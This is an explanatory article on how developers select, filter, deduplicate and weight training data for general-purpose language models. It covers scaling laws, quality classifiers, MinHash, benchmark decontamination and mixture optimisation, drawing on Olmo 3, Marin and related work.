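# Training data selection and how it shapes the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI

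## How a general-purpose model is trained and what goes into its corpus

Training data selection means deciding which text, code and other material an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, how much of each to use, and in what order. All the material a model learns from is its corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) treats selection as a function that takes a raw collection of data and a goal, and returns the dataset that best serves the goal once a model has trained on it. The goal is usually a more capable model, but it can also be a cheaper training run, less toxic output, or more accurate test scores, for which developers remove test questions from the training text.

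A general-purpose model can carry out many kinds of task, whereas a spam filter or a chess program has only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes image and video generators and some models of biological molecules in this category. Most research on data selection, however, concerns language models. The report also distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. This distinction matters for any claim about training data, because a chatbot may refuse a request due to a separate filter rather than anything the model learned.

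### From web pages to a working assistant

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model's training from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, is one that does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of two language models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

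Building a corpus starts with collecting documents. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 238 million PDF files from a crawl aimed at academic sites. It removed duplicates, spam and pages it judged poor, added code and some smaller collections, and ended with a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens. A token is the unit a model reads, either a short word or a piece of one, and a thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. The team then drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from the pool.

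In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. Suppose a page contains the sentence "The kettle boiled, so she made some tea." Given everything up to "some", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.60 to "tea" and 0.25 to "coffee". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, here −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If it had given "tea" only 0.05, the penalty would have been 3.0. The loss is the average of these penalties. After each batch of text (8 million tokens for the larger Olmo model), an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

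The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can therefore train on trillions of tokens. Predicting the text of a chemistry textbook or a Python file well also requires some grasp of chemistry or Python. This stage produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected mixture. Olmo 3's mid-training uses 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question-answer pairs. The mixture also includes some instructions and worked reasoning, so that the model is trained on both before post-training begins. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, many from long documents, then prepare it for long inputs. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, find much the same aims across the industry.

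*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "mid-training" has no standard definition, and the stage's share of training varies widely between models. By the figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), mid-training supplied about 2.5% of the next-token training of the smaller Olmo 3 model (150 billion tokens, including long documents) and nearly 29% of that of SmolLM3, an open model from the company Hugging Face (3.2 trillion tokens). *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes a 12.5-trillion-token run with no sharp boundary between stages, in which the mixture shifts slightly at every step from general web text towards science, mathematics and code.

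Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning it on example conversations. They may then give it pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well. The score can come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result. Post-training datasets are much smaller than the corpus. They contain 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, in both cases less than 1% of the tokens used in earlier training. These counts understate reinforcement learning, however, because the model also learns from text it generates itself.

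For the larger Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. The team then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips because the results kept improving.

When people use the finished model, its parameters normally stay fixed. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This uses more computing power per question, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has brought large gains in mathematics, code and science. Developers also attach tools such as web search and memory. A search tool can give the model text that its developers excluded from the corpus.

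### Tokens, parameters and compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run consumes. A good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The model spends about two operations per parameter on each prediction, and the training algorithm about four more on working out the correction. For the larger Olmo 3 model, 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens give about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

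D is the total number of tokens a model is trained on, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers trained one 600-million-parameter model on about 9 billion tokens of English Wikipedia for about 17 epochs, and an otherwise identical model on about 130 billion tokens of educational PDFs for 1.2 epochs. Each model was trained on a little over 150 billion tokens in total and so took about the same compute to pretrain, but the second had fourteen times as much distinct text.

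With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Until 2022, developers tended to choose larger models, following a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, who advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

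Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute in three ways. One of them was to fit the final loss to a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. Minimising L for a fixed C gives the best split of compute between model size and tokens. All three methods imply that the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so a model twice as large should be trained on about twice as many tokens. With ten times the compute, each should be roughly 3.2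 times as large.

To test the prediction, the team trained a model a quarter of Gopher's size with the same amount of compute. This model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla's ratio. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt*, later found faults in the fitted formula, but their corrected version agrees with the other two methods, so the near-even split still holds.

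Developers now train on far more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, and each use of a larger model costs more. A company with millions of users therefore does better to overtrain a small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the formula above, its training took about 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a 78-billion-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio. Meta gave up some performance for a model that costs about a tenth as much to run.

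Production models are now commonly trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The highest ratio may be 60,000, listed for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a running table of figures from developers' own reports. The ratio also depends on which parameters are counted, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. In Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table covering models from 2022 to mid-2025, DeepSeek-V3 has 22 tokens per parameter but 400 per active parameter. By either count, the demand for text has grown enormously, and the supply of human writing is limited.

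### What a corpus contains

OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2, had roughly 9 billion tokens in 2019. The Pile followed in 2020 with 886 gigabytes in 22 parts, including medical papers, code, legal documents, film subtitles and books. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) gives 15 to 40 trillion tokens as the usual range for recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Held's project, Marin, gathered 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, about 2,800 times as many as OpenWebText. These counts are only roughly comparable because developers split text into tokens in different ways. The 12.5 trillion tokens of *Motif 3* would be more than 15 trillion under the other methods its developers tried.

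Most of the material comes from the web. By late 2023, Albalak and colleagues report, Common Crawl held around 250 billion pages and was adding 3 to 5 billion a month. Many datasets with different names turn out to be largely the same pages, because their makers all drew on this archive. The pretraining mix of Olmo 3 shows what a corpus looks like after selection:

| Material | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
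|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers with their LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

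Training leaves out nearly half of the available web text, but uses the code about three times and the mathematics pages more than four times. About one in 2,400 tokens comes from Wikipedia and its sister site.

Training on books has caused legal trouble. The Pile included Books3, a collection copied from a piracy site, until a Danish anti-piracy group forced the collection offline in 2023. Marin accepts only datasets whose creators license them permissively or explicitly allow model training. Its books come from the Institutional Data Initiative, which publishes them openly.

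The newest ingredient is synthetic text, which a model has written from scratch or rewritten from a human source. The amount used varies widely. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* quotes Meta as saying it used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1 in mid-2024. A few months later, Microsoft reported 40% synthetic text and another 15% rewritten web pages for Phi-4. The company Arcee pretrained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, and its data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model. The small models that *It's All Training* focuses on were pretrained entirely on synthetic text.

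### What companies keep to themselves

The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their data mixtures, so outsiders do not know how closely those models fit this picture. Bengio and colleagues describe disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, though they accept that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information. The tracker lists even the number of training tokens as undisclosed for Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2, although both are open-weight, meaning their parameters can be downloaded.

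Secrecy about training corpora can also make experiments misleading. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open research on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models whose corpora are undisclosed. If the test questions were already in the corpus, a researcher may credit the new method for results that came from the model having seen those questions before.

Controlled evidence requires two models that differ only in their data, so most of it comes from smaller open models. Whether the findings hold for models a hundred times larger is often a guess. Developers make the same guess when they choose data for their own models. The Olmo team chose its mixture with the help of 30-million-parameter models, about a thousandth the size of the largest model it went on to train. Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions,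 so the team instead measured how much probability they gave to the correct answer. Such experiments can still miss the effects of data on abilities that appear only in large models.

### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about what makes a model capable. Some credit the corpus, while others credit computing power and expect careful filtering to matter less as compute grows. Still others credit the training that follows pretraining. The share of compute used at each stage does not resolve the disagreement. Base-model training took over 90% of the compute behind Olmo 3, yet Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. Post-training may be adding abilities or drawing out what the base model had already learned.

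Developers also disagree about when to address risk. A developer who does not want a model to help with a weapon, repeat a prejudice or deceive its users can leave the relevant text out of the corpus, or can include it and train the behaviour away afterwards. Leaving the text out addresses the risk before the model develops the ability, but the model also loses whatever else it would have learned from that text. Later training is quicker to revise, but it may leave the knowledge in the model's parameters, where someone else could extract it.

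## How developers filter, deduplicate and weight training text

Developers turn web pages into a corpus with a pipeline, a series of programs that remove, edit or label documents. Suppose a page contains 500 words of instructions for descaling a kettle, surrounded by a menu, a cookie notice, adverts and links. A typical pipeline extracts the text from the page's code, identifies the language and applies simple rules to discard junk. It then removes duplicates, scores the page for quality and checks it for questions from tests used to evaluate models. Finally, the developer decides how often pages of this kind should appear in training. The order differs between pipelines, and some of the newest ones merge several steps.

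### Extracting the text and discarding junk

A web page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. An extraction program must keep the main text and drop the menus, usually by applying hand-written rules about the page's structure and the density of its links. Extractors differ in which layouts they handle well. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining several of them recovers far more usable text than the best one alone. Later steps work only on the extracted text, so they can't recover anything lost at this point.

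A small classifier then identifies each page's language. Many developers use fastText, a program that classifies text by its words and short letter sequences and is fast enough for billions of pages. A developer building an English corpus keeps a page if the classifier gives English a high enough probability.

Rule-based filters discard pages that are too short, contain too many symbols or repeat the same lines. These rules need little computing power, but most of them keep or drop a whole page even when its quality varies from one part to another. To measure the rules' accuracy, Yu and colleagues had a large language model assess 5,000 pages. The model rated 31% to 65% of the discarded pages as worth keeping, depending on the rule.

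The team also cleaned the same 18 million web pages using the rules of three well-known corpora and trained models on the results. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy).

| Cleaning method | Tokens left | Score, 1.4-billion-parameter model | Score, 2.8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.69 billion | 22.5 | 28.0 |
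| C4 rules | 5.06 billion | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| FineWeb rules | 5.16 billion | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 7.04 billion | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| ReScraper | 7.44 billion | 27.3 | 31.8 |

Both models performed worse when trained on text filtered with the C4 rules than on the raw text. Repetition may explain part of this. The larger model trained on 55.9 billion tokens, so it went through the C4 selection about eleven times but the raw text only about three times. In a shorter run, a 400-million-parameter model went through the C4 selection less than twice and performed slightly better with it than with the raw text. The value of a strict filter therefore depends on how much text the developer starts with.

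Filtering rules that check surface features also miss errors in content. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that StarCoder2's code filters let through 93.6% of the output of Poison Fountain, a tool that feeds faulty programs to web crawlers.

Language models can now extract and filter text together. ReScraper, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads all the visible text of a page and lists the lines to remove. It then keeps, edits, rewrites or deletes the remaining text. It could cut an advert from the middle of the kettle instructions, whereas a rule would have to keep the advert or discard the whole page. Models trained on its output scored 3.8% to 4.7% higher than those trained with the best rival method.

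*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a method that gives a large language model raw HTML and a written description of useful training text. From the same web pages, this method yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as the pipeline of DCLM, a 2024 benchmark for data selection. Models trained on those tokens had up to 12.9% lower loss, measured in bits per byte so that differences in how text is split into tokens do not affect the comparison. Running a large model over the whole web would be slow and expensive, so the project trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it. The cascade matched the large model's decision to keep or discard a page 94.6% of the time and produced a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

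### Finding near-duplicates

The kettle page may appear in a crawl many times, because other sites copy it and the crawler returns to the same address. Duplicates waste compute and give some pages more weight than the developer intended. Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns text into a number and always gives identical texts the same number. But a copy with one changed word gets a completely different number, so developers need another way to find near-duplicates.

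They usually start by breaking each document into short overlapping phrases. Take these two sentences:

- A: "Rinse the kettle twice before making any tea"
- B: "Rinse the kettle twice before making any coffee"

Each contains six three-word phrases. Five are the same in both, and each sentence has one of its own, so there are seven different phrases in total. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of phrases they share divided by the number of different phrases in the pair:

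J(A, B) = 5 / 7 ≈ 0.71

Storing and comparing every phrase of every document would take too long. MinHash estimates the similarity from a short list of numbers for each document. A hash function gives every phrase a number that looks random, and the program records only the lowest number in each document. It then repeats this with other hash functions. Here are three, with invented values:

| Phrase | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
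|---|---|---|---|---|
| rinse the kettle | both | 52 | 17 | 88 |
| the kettle twice | both | 31 | 64 | 45 |
| kettle twice before | both | 9 | 73 | 26 |
| twice before making | both | 77 | 38 | 59 |
| before making any | both | 40 | 25 | 93 |
| making any tea | A only | 66 | 81 | 12 |
| making any coffee | B only | 23 | 90 | 70 |
| **Lowest in A** | | **9** | **17** | **12** |
| **Lowest in B** | | **9** | **17** | **26** |

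The lowest numbers match for two of the three hash functions, which gives an estimate of 0.67. This works because each of the seven phrases is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, and the two documents' lowest numbers match exactly when that phrase is in both. The chance of a match is therefore 5/7, which is the Jaccard similarity. With a hundred or more hash functions, the estimate becomes fairly precise.

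There are still far too many pairs to compare. A collection of 18.71 billion documents, the size of the one that Marin gathered, has about 1.7 × 10²⁰ of them. Programs therefore cut each document's list into groups and compare two documents only if all the numbers in at least one group match. With b groups of r numbers, the chance that a pair with similarity J passes this test is

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

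With 14 groups of 8 numbers, a pair with similarity 0.5 passes about 5% of the time, the kettle sentences pass about 63% of the time, and a pair with similarity 0.9 almost always passes. By choosing b and r, the developer sets how similar two documents must be for the program to treat one as a copy.

MinHash takes a moderate amount of computing time. NVIDIA's *Curating Trillion-Token Datasets* reports 37 hours for a 4.5-terabyte dataset on ordinary processors and 3 hours on the company's graphics chips. The method assumes that shared wording means shared content, which is not always true. Two weather reports written from one template may differ only in the figures that matter, while a thorough paraphrase of the kettle page would count as new. MinHash also misses passages that recur in otherwise different documents, such as licence notices. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset of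 about 10 trillion tokens, removed such passages by searching for exact matches within documents.

The amount removed depends heavily on the starting material. A talk at PyData Seattle, *Building Web-Scale Data Pipelines* (2025), describes a pipeline that began with 248 billion raw web documents and cut their volume by 90% through deduplication. Marin began with published datasets, many of them already partly cleaned, and removed 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion of its 25.25 trillion tokens, or 8.4%. Duplicates accounted for more than 99% of the tokens Marin removed. This may be what Held means by writing, in a caption to a diagram of Marin's pipeline, that deduplication removes "most tokens", since it did not remove most of the tokens in the dataset.

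### Scoring pages for quality

Many developers use a classifier to find the most useful pages, because a page can be unique, well formed and in the right language but still add little to what a model learns. They first choose a small set of trusted documents, such as encyclopedia articles or good answers to questions. They then convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and train a binary classifier on these embeddings to tell trusted documents from ordinary web text.

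The classifier gives each new page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the page came from the trusted set. The developer ranks the pages by score and keeps the top share. If the cut-off for the top tenth is 0.70 and the kettle page scores 0.62, the developer discards it. Albalak and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers train a language model on the trusted set and keep the pages that it predicts well.

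OpenAI used a classifier of this kind for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta filtered Common Crawl for its first LLaMA model with Wikipedia as the trusted set. Two public projects in 2024 made such filters much easier to compare. One of them, DCLM, offered 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes and 53 tests, so that teams could change the data and hold the rest constant. The trusted set for DCLM's own filter combined explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with a collection of instructions and answers.

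The other project was Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which produced 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The company filtered the main dataset with rules, removed duplicates, and tested its choices by training models on the results. For a smaller version called FineWeb-Edu, it used a classifier to rate pages for educational value from 0 to 5 and kept 1.3 trillion tokens from highly rated pages. Models trained on this subset did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

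The right strictness for a filter is harder to determine. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared filters of varying strictness while holding the amount of training text constant. As the filters became stricter, accuracy across 13 tasks first rose and then fell. The strictest filters kept pages that superficially resembled the trusted set, regardless of their quality.

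Later results also differ on how strictly to filter. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), which covers 20 languages, models trained on filtered text matched the baseline with as little as 15% of the tokens. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping 10% to 20% of the text gave consistently poor results, and a filter that kept 56% did best. These findings are compatible, since a strict filter can save a lot of training without producing the best model. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, up to ten passes through a strictly filtered set can beat one pass through a set ten times larger, if the developer adjusts the training recipe. Whether this advantage holds at very large scale is disputed.

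Classifiers used for filtering can discard useful pages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, of the useful factual pages among the top five search results, only 35% reached the final corpus. The filters removed 24%, and the other 41% were never in the raw collection.

To improve the filters, the developers had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two had similar accuracy but ranked documents differently. Adding the documents that the larger classifier rated highly gave the most consistent gains, so the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text. Because running the larger classifier on everything would have taken a lot of compute, the team first used lightweight filters to discard the clearly irrelevant pages. This kept about 95% of the relevant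 documents and used less than a tenth of the compute.

### Why quality filters raise test scores

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) shows that the usual explanation for classifier filtering, that the trusted set is too small to train on and so the classifier finds more text like it, is largely wrong. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues filtered a web collection of 32 trillion tokens using several trusted sets and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. The collection was so large that even the strictest filter left enough text to train on without repeats.

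With most trusted sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But it consistently made the models better at predicting the trusted set only when that set was ARC-Easy itself. With the others, loss on the trusted set fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. In two cases, a strict filter made the model worse at predicting the trusted set than no filter at all. This suggests that the filter did not work by collecting text like the trusted set, since that should have made the models better at predicting it.

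The reason lies in how the classifier computes its score. For a document x, an ideal classifier gives

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where p_trusted and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the trusted set and in ordinary web text. The score is high when a document is much more common in the trusted set than on the web, even if it is rare in both. Suppose that chatty how-to pages make up 20% of the trusted set and 20% of the web, while careful explanations make up 4% of the trusted set and 0.4% of the web. The how-to pages score 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.50, and the explanations score 4 / (4 + 0.4) = 0.91. A strict filter keeps only the explanations. The model then gets no practice with how-to pages, although they are a fifth of the trusted set.

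In effect, the classifier filters the trusted set as well as the web. To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the highest-scoring part fell steadily, while loss on the lowest-scoring part rose sharply. The highest-scoring part was also the most useful. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that part improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not.

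Another experiment tested whether a developer with unlimited trusted text would still gain from a filter. The researchers used one classifier to select the top 20% of the web collection and treated this selection as a new trusted set, large enough to train on directly. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this set and kept only the top 1% of the collection by its scores. A model trained on the trusted set scored 50.1%, while one trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%.

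They also compared the filter with importance sampling, which selects web text so that its overall make-up matches the trusted set. When the trusted set was a general collection of questions and answers, importance sampling gave better predictions of that set than the filter did, but lower test accuracy. When the trusted set was the test itself, importance sampling did better on both measures. Closely matching a trusted set helps if it contains exactly what the developer wants the model to learn, which few trusted sets do.

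A high classifier score therefore mainly shows that a page resembles common tests in style or subject, not that it is good in general. The researchers proposed a stricter standard, under which one text is cleaner than another if training on it gives better predictions even of the dirtier text. When they scrambled the word order in a share of documents, the results roughly fit this standard, because models trained on less scrambled text usually did better on more scrambled text as well. Classifier scores produced no such pattern.

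The accuracy results come from small models and mostly from a single test, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger models. The explanation should still apply to them, because the score is a ratio regardless of which model trains on the text. The researchers conclude that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text, and advise against looking for a tiny "golden" subset. Their own best results often came from very strict filters, but keeping 1% of a 32-trillion-token collection would still leave 320 billion tokens. A developer who started with less text would have to repeat the filtered text during training.

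### Keeping test questions out

A filter that selects text resembling tests may also select copies of test questions posted online. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on English-French models, planted test questions in a collection and ranked the documents with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked the planted questions so high that keeping the top 5% of documents would make them about 20 times as common in the training data. The Gaperon team's own classifier did not noticeably favour them, so the effect depends on how developers train the classifier.

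Most pipelines search their training data for test questions. Marin removes every document that its program flags for sharing an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what remained after deduplication. Exact matching takes little compute and rarely removes unrelated text, but it misses paraphrased or translated questions.

### Choosing the weights

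The remaining documents come from very different sources, and developers must decide how much of each to use. If they sampled each source in proportion to its size, the most common kinds of web text would dominate the corpus. Testing mixtures on full-sized models would cost too much, so developers compare them on small proxy models, as the Olmo team did.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. It has three steps. First, the team trains many proxy models, each on a different mixture, and tests them all. It then fits a regression, a formula that predicts test results from the weights of the mixture. Finally, it searches for the weights with the best predicted result and uses them for the large model. For each test i, the formula is

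error_i = c_i + exp(A_i1 × p_1 + A_i2 × p_2 + … + A_im × p_m)

where p_1 to p_m are the shares of the m sources, and the regression estimates c_i and the A values. A negative A means that more of a source lowers the error. Suppose code has an A of −2 on a programming test and the other sources have no effect. Raising code from 10% to 20% of the mixture then multiplies the part of the error above c_i by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82.

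Earlier methods differed on nearly every detail, including whether to train 4 proxy models or 512. Chen and colleagues tested these choices and found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. They recommend at least 3 × (m + 1) runs for m sources. Proxy models with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures much as a 1-billion-parameter model did, with a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation fell to 0.73 for proxy models with 1 million parameters.

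The supply of text also limits the choice of mix. If code makes up 5% of the available tokens and the best mix calls for 40%, a training run as long as the whole collection would repeat all the code eight times. The team therefore capped repetition at about four passes. It also penalized mixes that moved far from the sources' natural shares. Without the penalty, the predicted results were better but the actual ones were worse, because the search favored mixes whose results the prediction formula overestimated.

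For 24 sources, the rule requires 75 proxy runs, each training a 30-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens. Together they take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 7% of the compute for the 1-billion-parameter test model and a negligible share of the compute for a large one. The total grows when developers keep adding and revising datasets, as the Olmo team did. The team found that it could freeze the relative weights of the unchanged sources and recompute only the rest, which needed 74% fewer proxy runs and kept 95% of the gain. With the best mixture found by reusing earlier weights, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about a third of the training steps to match one trained on the sources in their natural proportions. The method still relies on small models to predict large ones, and the team made direct comparisons only up to 1 billion parameters.

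Marin used the same approach on a larger scale. Removing duplicates and test questions left about 23.1 trillion tokens. An embedding model sorted the documents into 40 topics, and a quality scorer put each document in one of five bands, which made 200 buckets. The band thresholds were different for code, prose and mathematics. The kettle page might land in the middle band of a household topic.

The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these buckets. The Olmix rule would have required at least 603. The team used a regression on the test results to guide the final weights. Marin can repeat the best buckets many times and sample the poor ones lightly, whereas a filter with a cut-off would discard the poor ones. Held argues that lower-quality text is still useful because much of the text a model has to process in use is messy.

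Marin began training its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, in August 2026 on a planned 18 trillion tokens (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Training finished on 5 November. The training curve in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) shows two changes to the data mixture during the run, so even a thousand experiments did not settle the mixture weights in advance.

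### Selecting text during training

Filters and mixture weights treat a page as equally useful throughout training. But the same page may help a model that has barely learned English and teach nothing to one already trained on a thousand similar pages. Some researchers therefore estimate how much each document would improve the model at its current stage of training.

The estimate starts from a target set, a sample of text that the developer wants the model to predict well. Training on a document changes the parameters slightly, and for a small change

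change in target loss ≈ g_1 × Δ_1 + g_2 × Δ_2 + …

where each Δ is the change in one parameter and each g is the rate at which the target loss rises with that parameter. Take a model with only two parameters and rates of 2 and −1. A document that changes the parameters by −0.03 and +0.01 lowers the target loss by about 0.07. One that changes them by +0.01 and +0.04 lowers it by about 0.02, so the first is more useful.

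Classical influence functions estimate the effect of a document on the fully trained model. They require a matrix with one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Later methods use approximations. One of them, MATES, trains a small model to predict the influence of each document. Its successor, Group-MATES, also accounts for overlap between documents, because a second page on the same topic adds less once the model has trained on the first.

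*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) makes the estimate at every training step. For each text in a batch of candidates, it estimates the update the text would cause and scores the text by how far that update would lower the target loss. Unlike most earlier methods, it accounts for the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. It favours high-scoring texts but selects partly at random to preserve variety, and it lowers the scores of candidates that resemble those already chosen.

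OPUS compares compressed versions of the updates, which keeps the extra compute to 4.7%. Across ten benchmarks, it raised average accuracy by 2.2% over random selection. Models with GPT-2's design trained on 30 billion selected tokens also beat models trained on 200 billion unselected ones. An 8-billion-parameter model given further training on scientific text did better with 0.5 billion selected tokens than with the full 3 billion.

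These savings depend on some strong assumptions. The program considers only one step ahead and holds the optimiser's state fixed while comparing candidates, so it can miss text whose benefits come later. The target set also determines which text counts as useful. Wang and colleagues build theirs by searching the corpus for text that resembles benchmarks, which makes higher benchmark scores likely but gives less reason to expect gains in other abilities. The program also chooses text during training, so a developer cannot inspect the exact selection beforehand.

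## The case that data drives progress

A developer who selects text well can reach a given test score with less training. Some researchers hold that several years of such gains explain most of the improvement in models at a given compute budget. Forecasters usually divide progress in AI into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers whatever the growth in compute does not explain. In August 2025 Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued that this remainder combines better training methods with better data, and that better data accounts for more of it.

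Millidge's main example compares two families of open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to the training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text aimed at the abilities that developers test. In this argument, "better" data means data closer to the tasks people care about. Llama 2 probably contains more information on subjects that nobody measures, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

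The example doesn't isolate the quality of the text, because Qwen3's corpus is also much larger, so training a model of a given size on it took more compute. Millidge presented the case as a judgement from experience and proposed a cleaner test, which would train an old and a new architecture on both an old and a new corpus with the same compute, then compare the effects of changing the architecture and changing the data.

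### Measuring improvements in saved compute

Researchers compare improvements by their compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a model needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to answer 60% of a science test correctly when trained on an old corpus, but only 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP when trained on a new one. The new corpus has a gain of 4. The developer can reach the same score with a quarter of the compute, or use the full 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP on the new corpus and get a score that would have taken 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP with the old one.

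Gains from independent improvements multiply, so researchers divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a better corpus has a gain of 4 and a better optimiser has a gain of 2, together they have a gain of 8, which is three doublings. The corpus supplies two of those doublings, so it gets two-thirds of the credit.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, reviewed the evidence on how fast such gains accumulate. Published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1× to 300× per year, including their error bars. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. At 10× per year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, and their architectures look too similar to explain a difference that large.

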